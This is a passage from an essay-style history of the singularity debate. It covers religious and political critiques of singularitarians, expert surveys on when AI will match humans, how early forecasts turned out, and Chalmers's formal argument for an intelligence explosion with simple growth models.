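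One reader replied in a comment below Nordmann's essay that a history of accelerating technology would support the case for the singularity but isn't necessary for it, because the singularity depends on whether somebody can build an AI that improves itself. That could happen even if medicine and transport stopped advancing, so the grandmother comparison weakens Kurzweil's general law much more than Good's argument.

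Nordmann (2007) had made a deeper criticism a year earlier in *If and Then*, a paper about nanotechnology and human enhancement. It described a common mistake in ethical debate. A writer says, for example, that *if* scientists could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. The writer then treats the possibility as a fact, although nobody has produced any evidence for it, and accuses anyone who doubts the research of being complicit in murder *now*.

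He thought this mistake was wasteful as well as illogical, because ethical concern is a scarce resource and society should not devote it to "incredible futures". He also argued that even if a machine breaks no physical law, engineers may never be able to build it.

The case for fearing superintelligence depends on several "ifs" of this kind. People must be able to build human-level AI, it must improve itself greatly, its goals must be wrong, and its makers must fail to correct it. If each step had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. Anyone who treats the disaster as certain makes the mistake Nordmann described.

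Someone who gives a probability of "6 per cent" is not treating a possibility as a fact. Bostrom stated his uncertainty openly and argued that even a small chance of extinction deserved attention. Nordmann could fairly reply that the percentages are guesses and that the time would be better spent on existing problems, but that objection is about priorities and does not refute the advocates' reasoning.

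Some early speculation has proved useful. Nordmann gave the fear that machines might read people's thoughts as an example of premature worry, but in 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity. Michelfelder (2011) argued in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook.

Vinge had the last word in the special report. He agreed with Nordmann that using trends for outright forecasting was "asking for embarrassment", but thought that better hardware at least made a singularity possible. His view did not rest on faith alone, since he conceded that it could be a "showstopper" if thinking was not a form of computation, as Brooks had suggested.

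### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made the comparison most carefully. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) examined popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others alongside ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, and found the same story in both.

| Ancient apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil |
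|---|---|
| Evil forces make good people suffer. | The body limits learning and memory, and death destroys the mind. |
| God will soon defeat evil, as he has always planned. | Evolving technology will soon and inevitably overcome these limits. |
| The faithful will receive glorified, angelic bodies. | People will upload their minds into machines. |
| They will live for ever in a purified kingdom. | They will live for ever, eventually in cyberspace. |
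| The dead will rise. | Computers will recreate the dead in accurate simulations. |

The idea of the singularity closely resembles religious belief, and Kurzweil did not hide this. He called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. Geraci credited him with intellectual honesty for this openness.

Geraci also argued that Western beliefs about transcendent machines result from the apocalyptic beliefs of the surrounding culture. He contrasted this with Japan, where Shinto followers see spiritual power in human-made objects as well as natural ones. When Japanese factories first introduced robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. This suggests that religion affects how people receive robots, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, so the contrast is weak evidence about why Moravec and Kurzweil believed what they did. For a book published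 the same year, Geraci spent time among researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked. He argued that promises of transcendence help bring robotics prestige and money, which gives researchers a motive for making them that has nothing to do with faith.

Geraci wanted the public to notice religious ideas that might influence which research governments and companies pay for. He did not claim that the predictions were false. Not every scholar found the likeness so close. In a later summary, Geraci and Robinson report that Noreen Herzfeld, who studies religion and computing, thought the advocates of digital immortality were at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

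His parallels also fit Bostrom and the later Yudkowsky poorly. In their accounts, superintelligence has no plan to save anyone, and the outcome depends on whether programmers do their work well. But the anthropologist Beth Singler found that openly atheist communities among their followers, devoted to perfecting human reason, still returned to religious stories and images.

### Two philosophical versions

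*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 Springer volume, included two essays that addressed the charge. In one, Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, attacked the idea that a person could survive by being uploaded. Kurzweil and Moravec held that a person is a pattern, so anything with the same pattern is the same person. Proudfoot objected that a computer could run two copies at once. If both were the original person, they would be the same person as each other, which they plainly would not be. If neither is the original, a single copy would not be the original either.

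Proudfoot also cited psychological research suggesting that people adopt comforting beliefs to manage their fear of death. She accepted that this does not disprove the singularity, any more than it disproves religion. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in a printed reply, found the parallel with religion convincing but thought her fine distinctions about identity had no practical consequences. Those distinctions would matter to somebody deciding whether to be uploaded, but the argument about identity does not affect superintelligent AI, because such a machine would never have been a person.

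Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and philosopher, wrote the other essay with two colleagues. They compared the singularity with miracles because both are momentous events that are distant in time and that nobody can observe. They argued that a rational person would need a proof or good observational evidence to believe in it, and that supporters had neither. One premise, that people will eventually build human-level AI, is uncertain because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. Bringsjord and his colleagues therefore called the supporters fideists, people who believe on faith alone, but did not conclude that the singularity would never happen.

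Vinge answered that nobody can plan for the future by relying on proof. Planners consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. The essay had proposed one such sign, a program that could write other programs from a simple mathematical description. Vinge thought this sounded feasible with the computers of 2012, and language models now do it routinely. Bringsjord's standard works well against the claim that the singularity is certain, but it is too strict for the claim that it is possible, because almost no forecast of a new technology would meet it.

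### What the comparison leaves open

A theory's resemblance to a religious idea cannot settle whether the theory is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. Astronomers decided the matter by measuring radiation left over from the early universe.

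Motives matter when outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests heavily on his own judgement, so his hope of living to see it is a reason for caution. Anyone can examine the steps in Omohundro's argument about the chess program, whatever he hoped or feared. Some sympathisers saw the problem too. In *Singing the Singularity*, written for a transhumanist institute, Treder (2009) complained that the concept had become "over-invested with emotion, ideological leanings, and tangential agendas".

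Eden defended the debate on different grounds, complaining that critics often attacked the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, in which a hateful machine hunts people down. Careful authors rejected that story and worried that a superintelligence might be indifferent to people. It might treat them as hunters treated the sea mink, which they wiped out for its fur without malice. Eden also complained that the press confused dangerous machines with enhanced humans. He conceded that some versions of the singularity were implausible or incoherent.

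His complaint about films does not apply to Zorpette, Nordmann or Geraci, who criticised things that Kurzweil and Moravec had written, but his complaint about confusion does. Zorpette mentioned versions of the singularity without eternal life, then spent most of his introduction on eternal life. A successful attack on uploading does not answer Omohundro's argument about AI drives.

### From religion to ideology

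Later critics turned the religious charge into a political one. Raw Story's 2018 article *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* imagines an engineer who has charts showing that steam engines keep improving and concludes that they will one day redesign themselves, travel through time and rule people justly. The parody makes Nordmann's point about extrapolation but leaves out what was distinctive in Good's argument. Unlike a better steam engine, a more intelligent machine might well help to design its successor.

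In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known version of this charge, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, rationalism and effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. Gebru and Torres traced the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that their utopian hopes drive the race to build general AI, while that race harms real people.

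James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier form of the argument in 2023. They objected that it lumped together movements with very different politics, including left-wing ones, and treated them almost as a conspiracy. The disagreements within the bundle are deep, since it would include both Thiel and Yudkowsky. Gebru and Torres could reply that such opponents still share the belief that general AI matters more than almost anything else. Many founders and donors plausibly do, but the belief's origins cannot show whether it is true, just as Geraci's parallels could not.

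Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that does not depend on where the movement's ideas came from. Engineers test a product against a description of what it should do, they argued, and nobody can write one for a machine meant to do everything. They therefore wanted developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes. MIRI, which belongs to the movement they were attacking, expects companies to succeed in building general AI and for that reason also wants them to stop trying.

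## First dispute: how soon machines would match people

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom based their forecasts on the falling price of computing, a trend anyone could check. Most critics accepted the trend but doubted that it was evidence about software. Moravec believed that programs improve mainly because computers get faster, in which case a hardware forecast is also a rough forecast of machine intelligence. But if progress in software depends mainly on new ideas, human-level AI could still be a century away even if computers were fast enough for it by 2020.

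### The complexity brake

Paul Allen co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain-research institute in Seattle. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an essay for MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. AI Impacts, a Californian project that studies AI forecasts, summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Understanding the brain by then would require science to accelerate massively.

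Allen and Greaves thought brain science was more likely to slow down. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons. They called this the complexity brake. Under Kurzweil's law each discovery makes the next one easier, but they pointed out that a discovery can also uncover more that needs explaining. According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

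Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book and offered two main arguments. The first was that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. That is too little information to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a few patterns many times. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to decipher. The genome tells cells how to grow a brain, but the result also depends heavily on the cells' own chemistry and years of experience.

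His second argument was that software improves exponentially too. A production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped it up by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a further factor of 43,000. But nobody could specify intelligence as precisely as the planners could specify a correct answer.

The complexity brake has since slowed brain science, the route to AI that Kurzweil had favoured, more or less as Allen and Greaves expected. Researchers did not publish a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, until 2024. But AI advanced by another route, and the language models of the 2020s owe very little to such work. Engineers trained them from scratch on enormous quantities of text, without understanding the brain and often without understanding the finished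 model.

### What the surveys asked

Several groups looked beyond the strong opinions of Kurzweil and Allen and surveyed people who worked on AI. The median predicted dates in the AI Impacts list of surveys differ by decades, partly because the respondents and the kind of machine they were asked about varied between surveys.

In July 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the meeting that launched the field. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and 23 expected it within fifty years. Because the question covered "every other aspect" of intelligence, someone who believed that machines could do all human work but never feel anything might have answered "never".

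*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. The conference attracted people with very different expectations, and the survey asked about four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as a third grader would, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. The median date for an even chance of passing the Turing test was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). Asking respondents to imagine $100 billion in extra funding changed the dates by only a few years, although a typing error put the figure at $1 billion on some forms. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research, but AI Impacts thought that people who attend such a conference were probably highly selected for optimism. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the survey,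 had also founded the conference series.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cast a wider net in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They sent the question to four groups:

- people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, of whom 43 out of 88 replied, with a median of 2048;
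- people at two conferences on general AI, of whom 72 out of 111 replied, with a median of 2040;
- members of the Greek AI association, of whom 26 out of 250 replied, with a median of 2050;
- the hundred most-cited AI authors, of whom 29 replied.

The last group's answer matters most because its members were the least likely to have a special interest in the question, but the published figures for it differ. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2040, the same as the combined median, while Bostrom's 2014 book gives 2050.

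In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute that Allen had founded, polled the Fellows of AAAI, researchers whom the society honours for their work. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when people would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5 per cent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never.

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, whose founder, Katja Grace, has led four of them. She and her colleagues ask people who have published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without disruption. The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but its results did not appear until September 2026.

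| Respondents | Answers | Response rate | What they had to date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth anniversary, 2006 | 123 | unknown | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 81% chose over 50 years or never |
| AGI-09 attendees, 2009 | 21 | unknown | Passing a Turing test | Median 2040 |
| Four groups, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Doing most professions as well as a typical human | Median 2040 |
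| AAAI Fellows, 2016 | 80 | 41% | Superintelligence | 92.5% chose over 25 years or never |
| Conference authors, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Doing every task better and more cheaply | Median 2061 |
| Conference authors, 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same | Median 2060 |
| Conference authors, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The same | Median 2047 |
| Conference authors, late 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | The same | Median 2042 |

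*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, covers the latest results and notes that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. It would have fallen by only eight years if respondents had kept to their original date. Nearly all the change in that date came after 2022, once chatbots such as ChatGPT could hold a conversation, although computers had been getting faster throughout the period. Most researchers evidently took working software, but not faster hardware, as evidence that machines would match people sooner.

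### How the choice of people and words changes the answer

AGI enthusiasts expected human-level machines much sooner than the wider profession did. The enthusiasts surveyed in 2009 and in 2012–13 gave a median date of 2040 both times, while the conference authors surveyed in 2016 gave 2061. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since the conference authors were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is harder than passing a Turing test or matching a typical worker. By the end of 2024, the conference authors' median for this harder target was 2042, close to the enthusiasts' earlier answer.

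The same divide appears among people asked an identical question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 per cent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 per cent of staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey. The staff know far more about the technology, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company, and its staff may profit if that progress comes.

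Survey results also depend on who declines to answer. Müller and Bostrom urged recipients to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", which suggests that they expected sceptics to ignore the email. The same letter said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, so a researcher who disliked his views had a reason not to help. In 2023 AI Impacts offered respondents a payment or a donation to charity, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The 2024 survey may have the opposite bias. The researchers who ran it think it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

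Wording can shift the result by more than half a century. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation*. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer was 2116, against 2047 for every task. In the 2024 survey it was 2098, against 2042. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the question about occupations first makes respondents think of a job that will be among the last to go, so they start by picturing obstacles.

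Because of such results, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting a single median year. It combines the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations into a range, with a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range reflects the researchers' uncertainty better than a single year such as 2047.

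Etzioni's account of his poll went beyond the answers the Fellows gave. He combined "more than 25 years" with "never" and reported that 92.5 per cent of them placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline of his article was that experts did not consider it a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine that a date 25 years away is foreseeable and that Etzioni had never asked about danger.

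The Fellows' answers are also compatible with those Müller and Bostrom collected. A person who expected human-level AI in 2040, and superintelligence some years later, would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016. Etzioni showed that hardly any of the Fellows expected superintelligence soon, but someone who expected it in 2045 would have chosen the same category as someone who expected it in 2500.

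### Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions

Nobody can check the forecasts in these surveys until their dates arrive, so Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala examined older predictions. Their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. According to the abstract, quoted by Open Philanthropy, the experts contradicted each other considerably, and the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. Zorpette had raised the suspicion that Kurzweil chose a date just in time to save his own life. Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters did this and found no sign of it.

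Armstrong and Sotala's most famous finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Readers took this to mean that knowing about AI was no help in forecasting it. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding about non-experts to a mistake in constructing and reading a spreadsheet, and said that Armstrong and Sotala agree. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public dataset did not divide people into the two groups. The study therefore cannot show whether experts predict better than other people. A page on AI Impacts' wiki still repeats the original claim.

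The error does not affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years, but that finding has another weakness, which is that the database mostly covers people who chose to publish a date. Somebody who thinks human-level AI is very far off has little reason to publish one. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series, and most expected human-level AI to take at least fifty years. They were right, since it had not arrived by 2022. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole poll as one prediction. Their data are therefore good evidence against trusting people who announce a date, but poor evidence that AI researchers in general were too optimistic.

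Researchers still disagreed widely when journalists asked them for a date. In a World Economic Forum collection (2018), John Langford suggested perhaps 20 years and Tomas Mikolov 50, while Kenneth Stanley said between 20 and 2,000. Goertzel joked that human-level AI would arrive on 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday.

### How the early dates turned out

Some of the forecasters' dates have passed, and others are close enough to judge. The table starts with the hardware forecasts, which have been the most accurate.

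| Forecast | Date predicted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer reaches 10^14 operations a second (Bostrom) | 2004–2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Fastest supercomputer reaches 2.5 × 10^17 (Bostrom) | 2015–2024 | Reached in 2020 |
| $1,000 computer reaches 10^14 (Moravec) | Before 2030 | Roughly reached in 2025 |
| $1,000 computer reaches 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2019 | Not reached |
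| Neuroscientists know enough about how the brain learns (Bostrom) | 2012 | Not reached |
| Vacuum cleaner maps a house (Moravec) | Before 2010 | On sale in 2010 |
| General-purpose robots run many applications (Moravec) | About 2010 | Not reached |
| General-purpose robots learn like a mouse (Moravec) | About 2020 | Not reached |
| Machine matches people and passes a Turing test (Kurzweil) | 2029 | Open |
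| Superintelligence, at less than 50% probability (Bostrom) | 2033 | Open |

Japan's Fugaku supercomputer passed Bostrom's upper estimate in June 2020, near the middle of the range of dates he predicted. Moravec's prediction of a cheap computer is harder to judge. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. Its price is close to $1,000 in 1998 money, but that doesn't include the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power and an earlier date. Six years after that date, the same card was about 200 times too slow, although the gap is smaller at the low precision that many AI programs use.

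Software did much better in language and mathematics than most critics expected. In 2025 two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that judges in a five-minute Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that AI models do better than the index's human baselines on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions.

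In September 2026, OpenAI made an even more ambitious claim, announcing an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) mentions the announcement but does not assess the proof. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving any of these problems by 2040 at 30 per cent or less.

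The forecasters were most clearly wrong about household robots. Moravec was nearly right about the robot vacuum cleaner, since Neato began selling one with a laser mapping system in 2010. But the general-purpose robots he expected at about the same time have not appeared, and Brooks's mid-2026 review shows they are still far off. Moravec had also expected intelligence to develop from useful robots, but it appeared first in programs without bodies.

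### Why both sides can claim support

The forecasters were right that much more computing power would transform what programs could do. With faster chips and far more data, neural networks learned to recognise objects, play Go and write fluent text. In 2000, Holland had cited Go as a problem that exponentially faster computers would not solve. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 by learning which moves were worth examining. Bostrom was wrong to think that backpropagation would be too slow, since engineers still use it to train nearly all such networks. Moravec's more general prediction, which relied on learning and computing power, has held up well.

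However, the forecasters were wrong to estimate only the computing power needed to *run* a mind. Koza had warned at the Stanford symposium that producing one might take far more. Outside analysts estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A computer as fast as Moravec's estimate of the brain, 10^14 operations a second, would need more than 6,000 years to perform that many. In Koza's unit, the total is 20 billion brain-seconds, about thirty times what a person lives through by age twenty.

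Companies got the extra computing power by spending more. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, or 28 to 34 times in all. If budgets had stayed the same and prices had halved every eighteen months, it would have doubled only nine times. Over the years Moravec had come to expect less spending, but AI companies kept spending more, so his forecast was partly right about the result but not about how it came about.

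Sceptics can also point to ideas that nobody predicted from hardware trends. One is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. It makes good use of many chips at once because it processes the words of a text in parallel, but somebody still had to invent it. A supporter of Moravec would answer that researchers try many designs and keep those that work best on the available computers, so faster computers helped them find this one. In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec how many trials the work would take, and nobody knows even now.

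Over the past few years, sceptics have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, though he reports that his own forecasts were also too slow. Eighteen months is also a short period over which to test views about what will happen over decades.

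### What would settle the rest

In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules make the bet a fairly strict test of his predicted date. Each of three judges questions the machine and three people for two hours apiece, so results from five-minute tests do not count. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and also seem at least as human as two of the three people. Kurzweil loses if no machine passes by the deadline, even if one is very good at mathematics. Sceptics may still deny that a machine that passes matches people at everything else.

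Without an agreed definition, the general question could remain open even after the machines exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, while 52 per cent of the whole group thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small and informal to represent the profession, but the respondents clearly had different things in mind.

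A stricter definition makes forecasts easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which matching people meant outperforming nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AI does this before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey also asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If AI meets this software standard by the forecast dates but still cannot do most office jobs, the sceptics will have good evidence that success on well-defined tasks is a poor predictor of success at other human work.

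A change in the trend would provide the best evidence on the original question about hardware. Companies cannot keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. If growth in computing slows and AI's progress slows with it, Moravec will have been right about what sets the pace, though human-level machines might arrive later as a result. If progress stalls while computing continues to grow, AI needs ideas it still lacks, as the sceptics always said. Robots would be a separate test, because a machine that could do every desk job but could not clear a table would not fulfil Moravec's forecast.

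In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. They had recently expected it later, but revised their forecast because of new estimates of how much AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data behind those estimates, so outsiders cannot check it.

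## Second dispute: whether machine intelligence would grow explosively

People who agreed about when machines would match humans could still disagree about what would happen next. Good thought the first machine to surpass people would soon leave them far behind, but he gave his reasons in only a few sentences. The 2009 AAAI panel doubted his conclusion and wanted a more careful definition of an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, supplied one in *The Singularity* (2010), which grew out of his Summit talk. He broke the argument into steps so that critics would have to say which one they rejected.

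### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence, which he also called AI++, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. He then argued from three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
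2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by about 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. The intelligence explosion he described could therefore take several decades, while Yudkowsky wanted designers to prepare for one that took weeks or hours.

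Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because his conclusion would then have been true by definition. For example, the argument fails if machines cannot design better machines, but a successful government ban on the research would not refute the argument, even though no superintelligence would appear.

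Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a decision not to pursue the research. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him they doubted the US government would stop the research, because another country might then get there first.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the premise about human-level AI. First, the brain seems to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers and physicists, such as John Lucas and Roger Penrose, held that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. Chalmers replied that the machine need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on some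 unusual physical process, engineers could try to use that process too.

Shulman and Bostrom found a subtler problem with the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligent life is so improbable that it arises on very few planets, anyone discussing it must live on one of them, so human existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In his 2012 reply to commentators, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers took the point seriously enough to rest his case mainly on brain emulation.

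### From human level to beyond it

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because even a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because engineers usually find ways to improve a program once it works.

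McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly find the answer to every problem for which it can quickly check an answer. Nobody has proved or disproved this, but most computer scientists believe it is false. For example, checking that a school timetable has no clashes is easy, but finding such a timetable for a large school may take impossibly long, even for a more intelligent machine.

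Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but pointed out that a machine could vastly outperform people without solving such problems perfectly. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott accepted this. Chalmers answered more simply that his second premise requires only a method that people can extend slightly, from just at the human level to just above it.

In his answer to IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hawkins argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, which take time and resources however good the design is. A brilliant newborn still has to learn medicine before she can treat anybody. This is a good objection to an explosion that takes days, but copying weakens it. Once one machine has learned medicine, its makers can copy that knowledge into a million others, as Moravec had pointed out. New discoveries would still have to wait for experiments,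 because copying only spreads existing knowledge.

Critics also questioned what exactly would explode. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a transhumanist institute, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define his three levels. The article does define them, but its comparison with a mouse provides no way to measure the distance. According to *The Singularity, Again*, the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that would not explode. If he was right, a machine could become much better at one trick without improving at the rest.

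Chalmers accepted that intelligence might not be a single quantity and restated the argument without that assumption. The new version needs one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that tend to improve with it. A good programmer can write a program that programs even better, and that program may also be better at scientific reasoning. Chalmers thought wisdom and happiness were less likely to improve in this way. An explosion might therefore produce machines that far surpass people in some respects but not in all the fields that Bostrom's definition covers.

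### Two models of growth

The third premise contains Good's central idea. Suppose each generation of machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more capable and works twice as fast. The first design takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. Chalmers used these figures to show how an explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence could reinforce each other. The total time is easy to calculate:

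*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years*

All the generations finish within four years, however many there are. Suppose instead that improvements become harder to find, so that each gain is half the previous one: 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. The table compares the two cases, both starting from a capability of 1.

| Generation | Years since the start | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
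| 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | just under 4 | 107 | 1.21 |

If gains stay steady, capability passes 100 times its starting value at the 49th generation, but if they shrink, it never rises much more than 21 per cent above the start, however many generations follow. The machines think equally fast in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how hard each next improvement is.

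The runaway case can't continue for long in the real world. The 49th machine would have to finish its design in less than a millionth of a second, and no factory could build it in that time. Chalmers acknowledged that physics would stop the process somewhere, but thought the limit was probably far above the human level.

Steady gains alone would not cause a rapid explosion, however. If each generation took two years, 49 generations would take 98 years. Growth would still be exponential, but people would have decades to get used to it. Zorpette's introduction to *The Singularity*, IEEE Spectrum's special report, described generations of superintelligent machines succeeding one another in weeks or days. For that to happen, designing and building a machine would have to speed up as much as the machine's thinking does.

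Suppose only half of the first two years is spent on thinking, and the other half on experiments and manufacturing that can't be sped up. The thinking time halves with each generation, but every generation still needs the other year. Reaching the 49th generation then takes about 51 years instead of four. In this model, the limits of experience and resources that Hawkins raised slow the growth without stopping it, which makes it closer to the gradual arrival Brooks expected than to an explosion.

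### Does a better mind find it easier to improve itself?

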